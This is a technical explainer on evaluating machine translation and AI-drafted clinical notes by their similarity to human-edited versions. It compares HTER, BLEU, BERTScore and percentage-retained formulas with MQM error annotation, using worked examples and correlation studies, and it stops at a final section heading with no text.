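# Similarity to human-edited output as a substitute for human error annotation

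## What error annotation does and what would replace it

In error annotation, people judge machine-written text by marking each error and usually recording its type and severity. People also correct much machine-written text before it is used. For example, a translator fixes a machine translation before the client gets it, or a doctor fixes a computer-drafted note before it goes into a patient's record. A program can measure in seconds how similar the draft (the system's output before correction) is to the corrected version. If that similarity tracked the draft's quality closely enough, nobody would need to annotate errors.

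Snover, Dorr and colleagues give an example from Arabic news in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. The system's draft was "the situation of the matter is linked to the dead bodies", and an editor changed it to "the matter is linked to the condition of the dead bodies".

An annotator might highlight "the situation of the matter", label it a mistranslation and call it a major error because it misleads the reader about what depends on what. This records one error with its location, type and severity. A similarity program counts edits instead. If moving a whole phrase counts as one edit, the correction takes two: moving "the matter is linked to" to the front and replacing "situation" with "condition". The program divides two edits by eleven words and returns only the result, 0.18. It would return the same number if the editor had replaced two good words with synonyms.

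### Marking errors and rating drafts

Most error annotation in machine translation now follows Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a framework presented in *MQM* (Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt, 2014). W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an error as a "violation of a rule of good writing or good translation according to specifications". Because specifications differ, the same wording can be wrong in a contract and fine in a chat message.

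*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted the framework to general machine translation, and much later work uses this version. Professional translators go through a document one segment at a time, where a segment is one or a few sentences. They highlight the faulty words and give each error a severity and a type, under headings such as accuracy, fluency, terminology and style. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, or appears somewhere prominent. A minor error is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. Each major error adds 5 points to the segment's score, each minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to analyse scores 25. A perfect segment scores 0, and the draft about the dead bodies would score 5.

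Freitag and colleagues chose those weights by trial and error. For a major error, they tried values from 1 to 10 and kept 5 because it separated the systems well and still gave a stable ranking. Someone with other needs can keep the marks and change the weights, which is a large part of annotation's appeal. A hospital could give wrong doses a weight of 100 without anyone rereading the texts, provided the annotators had marked them as a separate error type.

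*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a lighter version of error annotation. Annotators mark the faulty words and their severity, but not the error type, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. In one example, the English source is a line about transplanting collards, kale and chard, and the German draft translates collards as cabbages and chard as lard. The annotator gave the draft 17, though replacing two words would repair it.

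In direct assessment, people rate an output from 0 to 100 for how well it conveys the meaning, without marking errors or recording the reasons for their score. Single ratings are noisy, so researchers collect many. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, gathered between 15 and 80 ratings per translation from online workers, adjusted them for each worker's harshness, and averaged them. They also hid deliberately damaged translations among the real ones and discarded the ratings of anyone who could not tell the two apart. For German to English, that left 2,300 of the 7,100 ratings.

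### Cost, delay and disagreement

According to MQM guidance, annotation costs about one US dollar per segment with three annotators, though Freitag and colleagues call the figure highly variable. They estimated that a dependable ranking takes 951 rated segments per system for English to German, and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM segment can cost up to ten times as much as a plain rating, partly because trained annotators can charge double, and for some languages there are no trained annotators to hire. Developers also have to wait for the results, and every new version of a system produces new drafts to annotate.

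Annotators also disagree, which may be the more serious problem. Kocmi and colleagues had professionals annotate a set of German translations that already had an MQM annotation. These professionals found 0.53 errors per segment, while the earlier annotators had found 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the different groups of annotators.

Much of this seems to come from annotators overlooking errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators their own annotations to check. The translators left over 80 percent of their old marks unchanged, but they also marked new errors amounting to 30 percent of the original number for Chinese to English and 41 percent for German. When they checked a colleague's annotations, they deleted more, between a fifth and a quarter of the marks. A substitute for human annotation therefore only has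 to be about as good as people who miss a fair share of the errors.

### Three texts to compare a draft with

"Similarity to human text" can mean three quite different arrangements, and claims about one often get carried over to another.

**An independent reference** is a correct text that someone wrote without seeing the draft. One reference can be used to score any number of drafts, so scoring is free once the reference has been paid for. But there are many correct ways to say the same thing. One of the independent references for the Arabic sentence reads "the matter is related to the state of the bodies". The draft needs four edits to match this ten-word reference, which gives a score of 0.40. The editor's corrected version has no errors but still needs three edits, or 0.30, so most of the draft's bad score has nothing to do with its error.

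**An edited version made for the evaluation.** Post-editing means correcting a draft until it is acceptable instead of writing the text from scratch. Here someone post-edits only to give a program a text to compare the draft with. Snover and colleagues coached their editors to change as little as possible, which mostly removes the penalty for harmless differences in wording. But the method still requires human labour. Their editors needed 3 to 7 minutes per sentence, whereas the MQM annotators in the study by Kocmi and colleagues took a median of 38 seconds per paragraph. The figures come from different languages and from systems almost twenty years apart, so their ratio means little, but it is hard to see any time saved. The post-editors also knew no Arabic and worked from four independent references that translators had already written.

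Alvarez-Vidal and Oliver's *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort* describes how translators post-edit machine output because clients want a usable translation. The edited version therefore exists whether or not anyone plans an evaluation. Only this arrangement removes the human work from the evaluation.

It also gives up control over the editing. A translator at work has no reason to minimize changes, and may rewrite a sentence out of taste or leave a clumsy one alone because the deadline is near. Snover and colleagues warn that even in their own setting, editors without coaching would take the easiest route, such as pasting in a reference, and the scores would come out much too high. They also had other people check every edited sentence, which often doesn't happen in ordinary use. These checkers changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence, nearly always to fix small slips that the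 editors had overlooked.

### How to test a substitute

The usual test is simple. Researchers take a set of drafts, collect human annotations or ratings for them, compute the similarity scores, and see whether the two go together. Suppose two annotators rate four drafts from 0 to 100 and a program gives each draft a similarity score on the same scale:

| Draft | Annotator A | Annotator B | Similarity |
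|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 12 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fit a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to the ranks, so only the order counts. Annotator A and the program put the drafts in the same order, so their Spearman correlation is 1. But the program's lower scores are close together and then rise sharply, so the Pearson correlation is 0.81.

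Both correlations between the two annotators are 1, although B is always 20 points harsher. Krippendorff's alpha reflects this difference. It is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same scores were shuffled at random. In the table, the average squared gap between A and B is 400, and chance would give about 514, so alpha is 1 − 400/514, or 0.22. An alpha of 1 means identical scores, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions.

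Human annotators mostly fall short of that. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found alphas well below 0.667 for MQM scores, and below it for nearly all language pairs and subjects with the lighter error span annotation. The glaring exception was Egyptian Arabic, at over 0.90. About 60 percent of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, which was the wrong variety, and the instructions told annotators to give such a translation zero. High agreement can just mean that the question was easy. (Almaghout and colleagues also wonder whether 0.667 is a realistic bar for work this subjective.)

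The study tested a rival substitute, language models that annotate errors themselves. On the error span scores, across 44 combinations of language pair and subject, the four models agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other in 20 to 32 cases, and significantly more in 3 to 8. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better, but the low agreement between human annotators would make that hard to establish.

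An edit count and an MQM total have different units, so researchers generally test similarity scores by reporting correlations, which cannot show that a score of 0.18 means one major error. A weak correlation may also result from inconsistent annotation. When the annotators in the study by Kocmi and colleagues repeated the task after two months, their new MQM scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.19 with their original ones. Averaging over many raters helps, which is why Graham and colleagues used so many.

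How well a measure agrees with error annotation also depends on whether the test compares whole systems or single segments. Freitag and colleagues had professionals give simple ratings from 0 to 6. These ratings put whole systems in nearly the same order as MQM did, but for single segments the rank correlation was only about 0.5. A measure can therefore be good enough for choosing between two systems but poor at finding the one dangerous note in a batch.

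The objections concern validity, reliability and flexibility. Validity is whether a score measures what people take it to measure, here the quality of the draft. Reliability is whether the score stays the same with another editor, another reference or another day. Flexibility is whether a measure allows for different correct wordings and weights errors by how much they matter for the purpose at hand. Graham and colleagues describe scores based on purpose-made edited versions as a compromise between human ratings, which are valid but on which raters agree poorly, and fully automatic scores, which are perfectly repeatable but lack that validity. The hybrid scores are less repeatable than fully automatic ones, though, because a second editor would have produced a different text, even if the program always gives the same score for the same two texts.

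### From keystrokes to GALE

People have rated machine translations since at least 1966, when ALPAC, a US advisory committee, had them judged for intelligibility and fidelity (Han, 2016, *Machine Translation Evaluation Resources and Methods*). Han dates the field's first use of an edit count, the word error rate, to 1992.

Two years later Frederking and Nirenburg, in *Three Heads are Better than One*, counted the keystrokes needed to turn each system's output into one "canonical" human translation. Deleting a character cost one keystroke, inserting one cost two, and deleting a whole word cost three. On a passage of 2,060 characters, their combined system needed 1,716 keystrokes, its separate components needed between 1,829 and 1,973, and a human translator's version needed 1,542. By this measure, the human translator was only slightly better than the 1994 system. Frederking and Nirenburg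 called the measure "not very satisfactory" because a text has many correct translations and the fair comparison is with the one closest to the output, which they had no way to generate automatically.

The US defence research programme GALE, which began in 2005, paid people to edit machine translations. Until then, the US standards institute NIST had scored systems mainly with BLEU, a program that counts the word sequences a draft shares with independent reference translations. Przybocki, Sanders and Le (2006) explain in *Edit Distance* that no automatic score had proved able to measure how useful a translation would be to its reader. Background studies, however, had indicated how many edits a text could need and still be directly usable by military personnel. Editors would therefore correct each draft to match the meaning of a reference, and software by Snover would count the changes, a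 measure now known as HTER. NIST's *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* (2010) lists a trial run in 2006 and evaluations in 2006, 2007 and 2008.

Przybocki and colleagues treated each edit as the repair of one error. In their worked example, a sentence about a blockade, the editor made seven edits against a 20-word reference, for a score of 35 percent. Four of those edits restored a single missing phrase, a comma and the words "the Israeli military", which an annotator would probably have marked as one omission. They conceded that the new evaluation would be neither automatic nor completely repeatable, because it relied on human editors' decisions.

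## How similarity to an edited version is calculated

Similarity measures take two texts and return a number. They differ in whether they compare letters, words, runs of words or meanings, and in what they divide by. The divisor can change the score considerably. Suppose a measure divides the number of edited words by the length of a text and subtracts the result from 1. If a doctor deletes two thirds of a long draft, the similarity is 33 percent when the divisor is the draft's length and minus 100 percent when it is the edited version's length.

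### Character edit distance

The simplest measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, had doctors correct computer-written notes of mock consultations. One note had "brother has diabetes" where it should have had "mother has diabetes". To find the distance between "brother" and "mother", a program fills in a table:

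| | (start) | m | o | t | h | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **r** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **o** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **t** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **h** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **e** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **r** | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each cell holds the fewest edits needed to turn the letters down the side, up to that row, into the letters along the top, up to that column. The first row and column count letters. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (delete a letter), the cell to the left plus 1 (insert a letter), and the cell diagonally up and left, plus 1 only if the two letters differ. To turn "brother" into "mother", changing "br" to "m" takes 2 edits. The remaining letters, "other", all match, so the cells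 down the diagonal stay at 2 until the bottom right corner, which gives the distance.

To compare texts of different lengths, the program has to divide the number of edits by a measure of text length. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), in which two physicians corrected 100 AI-written discharge summaries, uses the length of the draft. By that rule, the mistake about the brother counts as 2 characters out of 20, or 10 percent. Measured in words, it counts as one out of three, or 33 percent.

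### Word edits and moved phrases

Translation edit rate (TER) counts word-level edits. Besides inserting, deleting and substituting words, it allows moving a run of words, which counts as one edit regardless of the run's length or how far it moves. The program divides the number of edits by the length of the reference. If there are several references, it uses the edit count from the closest one and divides by their average length.

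Snover and colleagues show the weakness of this with a sentence from the news. The reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the draft is "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Apart from the missing "American", the draft means the same thing and reads well. The program scores it as follows:

1. It fills in the table described above, with words in place of letters, and finds that the draft needs 6 insertions, deletions and substitutions.
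2. It tries every permitted move and carries out the one that lowers this count the most. Moving "this week" to after "denied" lowers it from 6 to 3.
3. It repeats the search until no move lowers the count. In this example, no other move helps.
4. It adds the number of moves to the edits that remain, 1 + 3 = 4.

The three remaining edits replace "the" with "Saudi", replace "Saudis" with "Arabia", and insert "American". Four edits over 13 words give a score of 31 percent, which is poor for a nearly correct sentence.

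A move is permitted only if the moved words exactly match the reference words at their destination and neither was already aligned. The program takes the best single move each time because finding the best combination of moves is NP-complete and, in practice, far too slow for long sentences. The resulting count can therefore be higher than the true minimum. Punctuation marks count as words, and a wrong capital letter counts as an edit.

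Human-targeted TER, or HTER, applies the same procedure to an edited version of the draft. An editor who changes as little as possible would only insert "American", so the Saudi sentence would score 1/13, or 8 percent. Three quarters of its TER score came from harmless differences in wording. On the Arabic test sentences Snover and colleagues used, comparing with edited versions lowered the average from 49.6 edits per 100 reference words to 33.5, even though the higher figure already used the closest of four references. Most of the drop came from substitutions, which fell from 25.8 to 14.6, presumably because editors accepted many synonyms.

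HTER counts the edits needed to turn the draft into the edited version, but divides by the average length of the original references. Snover and colleagues wanted to stop "crafty annotators" from lowering the score by writing longer versions. If the divisor were the edited version's length, annotators could lower the score by replacing surplus words instead of deleting them, though not by adding words, since each addition counts as an edit. Suppose a 12-word draft contains two surplus words. Deleting them takes two edits and leaves ten words, for a score of 0.20. Replacing them with harmless words also takes two edits but leaves twelve words, for a score of 0.17. Dividing by the references' length gives both versions the same score.

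In ordinary post-editing there is usually no independent reference whose length could serve as the divisor. In *Estimating post-editing effort*, Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019) ran TER with the edited version as the reference, so its length became the divisor, and they also called the result HTER. The difference is usually small, but two figures labelled HTER may not be comparable if their divisors differ. The draft about the dead bodies, for example, scores 0.18 with the edited version's eleven words as the divisor and 0.20 with the reference's ten.

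### Word overlap

BLEU, introduced by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the draft also occur in a reference. For the Saudi sentence and its independent reference, the counts are:

| Length of run | Runs in the draft | Also in the reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 12 | 10 | 0.83 |
| 2 words | 11 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 3 words | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
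| 4 words | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |

A run of words counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The draft has "the" twice and the reference has it once, so only one counts. Without this rule, a draft consisting of "the" seven times could get a perfect score for single words.

The program then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, which is the fourth root of their product, here 0.35. Because a very short draft could score well by including only words likely to appear in the reference, BLEU multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If the draft has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is 1 when the draft is longer and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise. Here the draft has 12 words and the reference has 13, so the penalty is 0.92 and the final score is 0.32 out of 1.

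Replacing the reference with a minimally edited version, in which only "American" is new, raises the score to 0.77. The missing word still lowers the score by 23 points because it breaks up several runs. If the missing word had been the last in the sentence, every run in the draft would have matched, and the brevity penalty alone would have lowered the score to 0.92. How much an omission lowers the score therefore depends on where it falls in the sentence, which is unrelated to how much it matters.

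Papineni and colleagues intended the score for whole test sets, not single sentences. They warn that on a single sentence it will often differ from human judgement. For example, it heavily penalises the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They relied on such errors averaging out over a test set, so the score is little help to a hospital that wants to assess one note.

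ROUGE, a family of metrics common in work on summaries, instead measures how much of the reference occurs in the draft, so omissions lower the score directly. Ten of the 13 reference words occur in the Saudi draft, which gives a single-word score of 0.77. The ROUGE-L variant uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that series has nine words, from "this week information" to "Times", which gives a score of 0.69.

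### Embedding similarity

BERTScore is meant to recognize paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", because the incorrect sentence shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. For every word in the draft, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision, *P*. It then finds the most similar word in the draft for every word in the reference, and that average is the recall, *R*. The usual score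 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Even unrelated sentences get fairly high raw scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed the average score, *b*, of a million random sentence pairs and rescaled every score to (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.85, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their ranking.

The method handles synonyms better than an edit count does, but it handles opposites poorly because people use them in much the same contexts, which makes their embeddings similar. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) compares translations containing one critical error, which distorts the sentiment of the original, with translations containing one harmless error. The average scores differed by at most 3 points on each of the three measures in the title, and BERTScore still gave the translations with critical errors 0.85. *This is not correct!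 Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a similar result by Leung and colleagues, who tested BERTScore on 20 equivalent and negated sentence pairs and found high scores despite the negations.

An optional setting gives rare words more weight. Each word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so a word found in every sentence would have zero weight before a small adjustment for unknown words. This setting would probably make the problem with negation worse, since "not" is one of the most common words in English.

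### Percentage retained

Some companies that sell clinical note software report how much of a draft the doctor kept. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the formula used by the vendor in a pilot at the University of California, Davis:

percentage retained = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final note)

A word edit is an added, deleted or substituted word. The similarity score amounts to 1 minus TER, with the edited version as the reference and without moves. Moving a ten-word sentence to another part of the note can therefore count as 20 edits (ten deletions and ten additions), where TER would count one. This matters because notes do need such moves, and the doctors in the study by Moramarco and colleagues commented 38 times on statements in the wrong order.

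If a doctor cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words and changes nothing else, the 200 edits are divided by the 100 words that remain, so TER is 200 percent and the percentage retained is minus 100. When a doctor only deletes, the percentage retained is negative if more than half of the draft is deleted. Additions alone cannot make it negative. A doctor who expands a 100-word draft to 300 words also makes 200 edits, but these are divided by 300 words, so the percentage retained is 33.

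Heavy cutting is probably not rare. In the 62,811 note sections covered by *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences, added 165,939 and replaced 52,542. The most heavily edited note in the Davis pilot is listed as exactly 100.0 percent changed, so the vendor may cap the figure, although the formula has no cap. Taylor and colleagues call the result the percentage of AI-generated words changed, which is slightly imprecise because the divisor includes words the doctor typed.

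Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose a different formula for the clinical software company Knowtex. Their score, Effort Reduction, is the number of draft words kept divided by the total number of words in the draft, so it can never fall below zero. The draft from the doctor who cut 300 words to 100 scores 33 percent. But added words don't affect the score, so the 100-word draft that needed another 200 words scores 100 percent.

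Kang and Zhang recognize this and also require a second figure, the share of the final note that came from the system. They describe Effort Reduction as the complement of HTER, but this is not quite right because HTER counts every missing word as an edit. The difference matters for clinical notes, where omissions were the most common error in the Davis pilot.

### What the formulas leave out

Scarton and colleagues give two machine translations that show how much an edit count can differ from a reader's judgment of a draft. The first is "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!", which should begin "Do not buy". The second is "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last", which is corrected to "The battery lasts 6 hours and it can be fully recharged in 30 minutes."

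The first draft gives readers the opposite of the original's advice, but fixing it takes only one edit over nine words, not counting punctuation, or 11 percent. Readers can understand the second draft with little effort, but Scarton and colleagues point out that it needs at least five edits. Under TER's rules it needs twelve (one move, five substitutions and six insertions) over fourteen words, or 86 percent. These scores are sensible as a measure of editing work, since the first draft is quicker to fix, but misleading as a measure of a draft's quality for readers.

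The same thing happens in clinical notes. Take a final note of 200 words and a draft that differs from it in one place:

| In the draft | In the final note | Word edits | Percentage retained | Effort Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brother has diabetes" | "mother has diabetes" | 1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| "history of osteoporosis" | "no history of osteoporosis" | 1 | 99.5 | 100 |
| "feeling sick to his stomach" | "nauseated" | 5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
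| "He is able to use a computer without help." | (deleted) | 9 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| a wrong dose | the same wrong dose | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The wordings are invented, except the one about the brother, but three of the errors resemble ones that physicians in the Davis pilot reported and rated for potential harm from 0 to 5. They rated an irrelevant detail about using a computer 1, an unsupported history of osteoporosis 3, and an improper dose in the treatment plan 4. If the doctor misses the dose, the percentage retained ranks these three in the reverse order of their harm ratings. Effort Reduction gives the draft with the missing "no" the same score as a flawless draft.

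Using an edited version does repair one fault, the penalty for wording that is different but correct. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) objects to comparing clinical notes with a "gold" note because there is no single perfect note. This loses most of its force when the comparison is with a correction of the same draft, provided the editor leaves acceptable wording alone. Other faults remain:

- A substitution costs the same whichever words are involved, so the score contains no severity. TER's inventors concede this themselves. Snover, Madnani and colleagues (2009), in *Fluency, Adequacy, or HTER?*, note that HTER treats an error in a name like a slip in verb agreement.
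- The score contains no error type either. TER's alignment does show where each edit falls, before the program adds them up, but the label "substitution" could mean a wrong fact, a wrong term or bad grammar.
- Corrections and preferences look alike. Nothing was wrong with "feeling sick to his stomach" except that the doctor preferred a clinical word. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports that 175 moderate editors removed a net 16.5 everyday terms on average, while 28 heavy editors, who probably restructured whole drafts, removed 133.2.
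- An error that the editor overlooks is in both texts, so it adds nothing to the distance. If the editor replaces something right with something wrong, the draft loses points for having been right.

Any measure that compares only the draft and the edited version will miss an error that the clinician left unchanged, because it scores identical passages as a perfect match. This applies even to embedding similarity and distances based on file compression. The evidence that a dose is wrong is in the recording of the consultation or the patient's chart, which the program never receives. Kang and Zhang accept that clinicians can sign notes that contain errors, so they pair their score with an audit of signed notes.

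The flexibility objection is partly right. Comparison with an edited version allows for other correct wordings to the extent that the editor does, but it does not weight errors by how much they matter.

### Changing the weights

Edits need not all have the same cost, and Snover and colleagues themselves called the fixed cost of a move "somewhat arbitrary". The 2009 paper introduced TER-Plus, which has ten adjustable costs and also recognizes synonyms, different forms of a word and paraphrases. A program repeatedly adjusts the costs in small steps and keeps the changes that bring the scores closer to a set of human judgements. For single segments in a separate test set, TER-Plus scores had a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for plain TER, though some of the gain must come from recognizing synonyms and paraphrases.

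The best costs turned out to depend on the judgement:

| Difference between draft and reference | Cost when tuned to ratings of meaning | Cost when tuned to HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Extra word in the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Word missing from the draft | 1.42 | 0.76 |
| Wrong word | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Phrase in the wrong place | 0.19 | 1.07 |

When people judged meaning, a missing word mattered about eight times as much as an extra one, whereas for HTER the two counted nearly equally. Snover and colleagues point out that some of this difference may reflect the different translation systems behind the two datasets. But a user with a new purpose would apparently need new weights, and therefore new human judgements. Tuning to meaning used 7,452 rated segments, and tuning to HTER used 16,267 edited ones.

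No tuning of this kind could rank the two examples from Scarton and colleagues correctly. The battery sentence is six words shorter than its correction, so any alignment leaves at least six words missing. If the penalty for a missing word is *w*, the battery sentence scores at least 6*w*/14, or 0.43*w*, while the sentence without "not" scores *w*/9, or 0.11*w*. Raising *w* raises both scores in proportion, and penalties for moves or substitutions can only raise the battery sentence's score. A paraphrase table might help if it contained the right phrases.

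Penalties that depend on the word would help. In TER-Plus, apart from paraphrases, an operation carries the same penalty whatever the word is. A hospital could list words that deserve a high penalty, including "no", "not", numbers and drug names. The measure would then heavily penalize the missing "no" before "history of osteoporosis", but also a doctor's change from "no fever" to "afebrile", which means the same. Distinguishing these cases requires a judgement about what each edit changes, which some newer measures try to automate. MQM instead weights errors that a person has already recognized and classified.

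Setting such costs from data would require severity ratings for many corrected errors, including enough serious ones. In the Davis pilot, physicians found an error with a severity of 4 or 5 in 19 of 356 notes. At that rate, clinicians would have to assess about 5,600 notes to collect 300 with serious errors. They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey, so the surveys alone would take roughly 60 hours, on top of the time spent reading the notes. A large health system could do this once, but it would be doing the error annotation that similarity is meant to replace, and might need another round for new software that made different mistakes.

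## Tests against human ratings in machine translation

Much of the trust in HTER comes from the experiment Snover and colleagues used to introduce it. They randomly picked 100 Arabic sentences from a 2004 evaluation and took the English translations from two systems, one of the weaker entrants and one of the best. Two judges had already rated each of the 200 translations for fluency and adequacy (how much of the original's meaning it conveys).

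Four native English speakers edited the drafts, two to each draft. Their coaching mostly covered which changes TER counts, and they compared techniques for keeping the count low. The editing tool displayed the current number of edits.

Snover and colleagues then correlated several scores with the average of the two judges' ratings. One of these scores was METEOR, which matches words and also different forms of the same word.

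| Measure | One independent reference | Four independent references | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TER | 0.390 | 0.539 | 0.630 (HTER) |
| BLEU | 0.325 | 0.391 | 0.579 (HBLEU) |
| METEOR | 0.493 | 0.550 | 0.602 (HMETEOR) |

Edited versions improved all three measures, BLEU the most. HTER scored highest, by a small margin. The best score without editing was METEOR's 0.550, and editing produced a fairly small gain over that.

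### Agreeing with the average judge

HTER correlated more strongly with the judges' average rating than the two judges' ratings did with each other (0.478). This is possible because averaging cancels part of each judge's error. If a draft deserves 60 and the judges give it 70 and 50, they are 20 points apart, but their average is exactly right.

The size of the effect can be calculated. If a score correlates with one judge at *a* and with the other at *b*, the judges correlate with each other at *r*, and their ratings are equally spread out, then the score's correlation with the judges' average is (*a* + *b*)/√(2(1 + *r*)). HTER's correlations with the individual judges were 0.506 and 0.575, which gives 1.081/1.719, or 0.629, matching the published 0.630 within rounding.

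A fairer test compares how well HTER and one judge predict the other judge's ratings. The two judges' ratings correlated at 0.478 with each other, while HTER correlated at 0.506 with the first judge's ratings and 0.575 with the second's. HTER therefore predicted each judge's ratings at least as well as the other judge did, but with 200 drafts the gap for the first judge could easily be chance.

If each rating is the judges' shared opinion plus an independent error, a single judge would correlate with the shared opinion at √0.478, or 0.69, and the average of two judges at 0.80. Dividing HTER's 0.630 by 0.80 gives an estimated correlation with the shared opinion of about 0.78. HTER would then match the shared opinion better than one judge does and about as well as the average of two.

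That result is respectable, but it doesn't show that HTER measures errors. The judges gave ratings without marking any errors, and half of each rating was for fluency. If both judges overrated smooth sentences, that bias would be part of what they agreed on. The judges also agreed so poorly with each other that HTER had a lower standard to meet.

Snover and colleagues nonetheless concluded that people who evaluate machine translation should create a new reference and count errors instead of giving subjective ratings. But editing is subjective too, and the four editors averaged 29.9, 31.1, 31.5 and 36.4 edits per 100 reference words. The gap of 6.5 between the highest and lowest is about half the gap between the two systems, which scored 39.7 and 27.2. The editors worked on partly different drafts, which may explain some of the gap between them. A developer who gave one system's drafts to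 the editor who made the fewest edits and another's to the editor who made the most could easily misjudge two systems of similar quality.

### The re-test on nine language pairs

By 2016 researchers treated HTER as a gold standard, the correct answer against which they tested other methods. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, used it in competitions for quality estimation, where programs predict how good a translation is without seeing a reference. Graham and colleagues doubted that the 2006 experiment justified this use, and they had four criticisms.

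The two systems that Snover and colleagues used came from opposite ends of the quality range. This can inflate a correlation, because even a crude measure can separate very bad drafts from good ones. They reported no significant difference when they used only one of the systems, but 100 drafts are too few to rule out a difference.

The experiment also covered only one language pair and had at most two annotators per translation. Graham and colleagues suspected that the judges agreed poorly, and the agreement level reported in the 2006 paper, the 0.478 above, confirms this. Graham and colleagues wrote incorrectly that the paper gave no precise level.

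Finally, the editors had learned to minimize TER in particular, which gave HTER an unfair advantage over HBLEU. Snover and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility. HTER's lead over HBLEU was also not statistically significant. The Williams test, which checks whether two correlations with the same ratings differ, gives a *t* of about 1.45, below the 1.97 required for significance at the 5 percent level.

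For the new experiment, Graham and colleagues sampled machine translations from 131 systems in WMT's 2013 competition, covering nine language pairs. Volunteers who didn't know the purpose of the work edited the translations in their native language. They were told to correct the grammar and match the meaning of a reference with as few changes as possible, but they were not taught what TER counts. An average of 22 online workers rated how well each machine translation conveyed the meaning of the reference.

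| Language pair | HTER | HBLEU | TER, independent reference | BLEU, independent reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.607 | 0.612 | 0.230 | 0.153 |
| German to English | 0.779 | 0.845 | 0.480 | 0.429 |
| Spanish to English | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.389 | 0.433 |
| French to English | 0.674 | 0.740 | 0.508 | 0.389 |
| Russian to English | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| English to German | 0.543 | 0.582 | 0.247 | 0.475 |
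| English to Spanish | 0.732 | 0.710 | 0.315 | 0.411 |
| English to French | 0.654 | 0.637 | 0.271 | 0.372 |
| English to Russian | 0.550 | 0.573 | 0.421 | 0.547 |

These results strongly support editing the draft instead of relying on one independent reference. HTER had a higher correlation than TER in every row, averaging 0.64 against 0.32, but the gain varied widely. From Russian to English, TER was nearly useless without an edited version. From English to Russian, plain BLEU, which required no editing, did as well as HTER.

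The tests do not support HTER's particular formula. HBLEU was significantly better than HTER for German to English and French to English, and the other seven language pairs showed no significant difference.

HTER's average correlation of 0.64 is almost the same as the 0.63 of 2006, but it should have been higher, because averaging over 22 workers removes far more noise than averaging over two judges. If the estimate of 0.78 from the Arabic data held generally, most of the nine correlations should be near it, but only the one for German to English is. Other differences between the experiments could explain this, since the new ratings ignored fluency and the new editors had no coaching.

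The samples were also small, so some of the variation between languages is probably chance. Czech to English had 70 translations, and the 95 percent interval around its correlation of 0.607 runs from about 0.43 to 0.74. Even so, three of the nine correlations were below 0.6, and Graham and colleagues concluded that HTER is sometimes too weak to replace human assessment.

### Why the ranking changed

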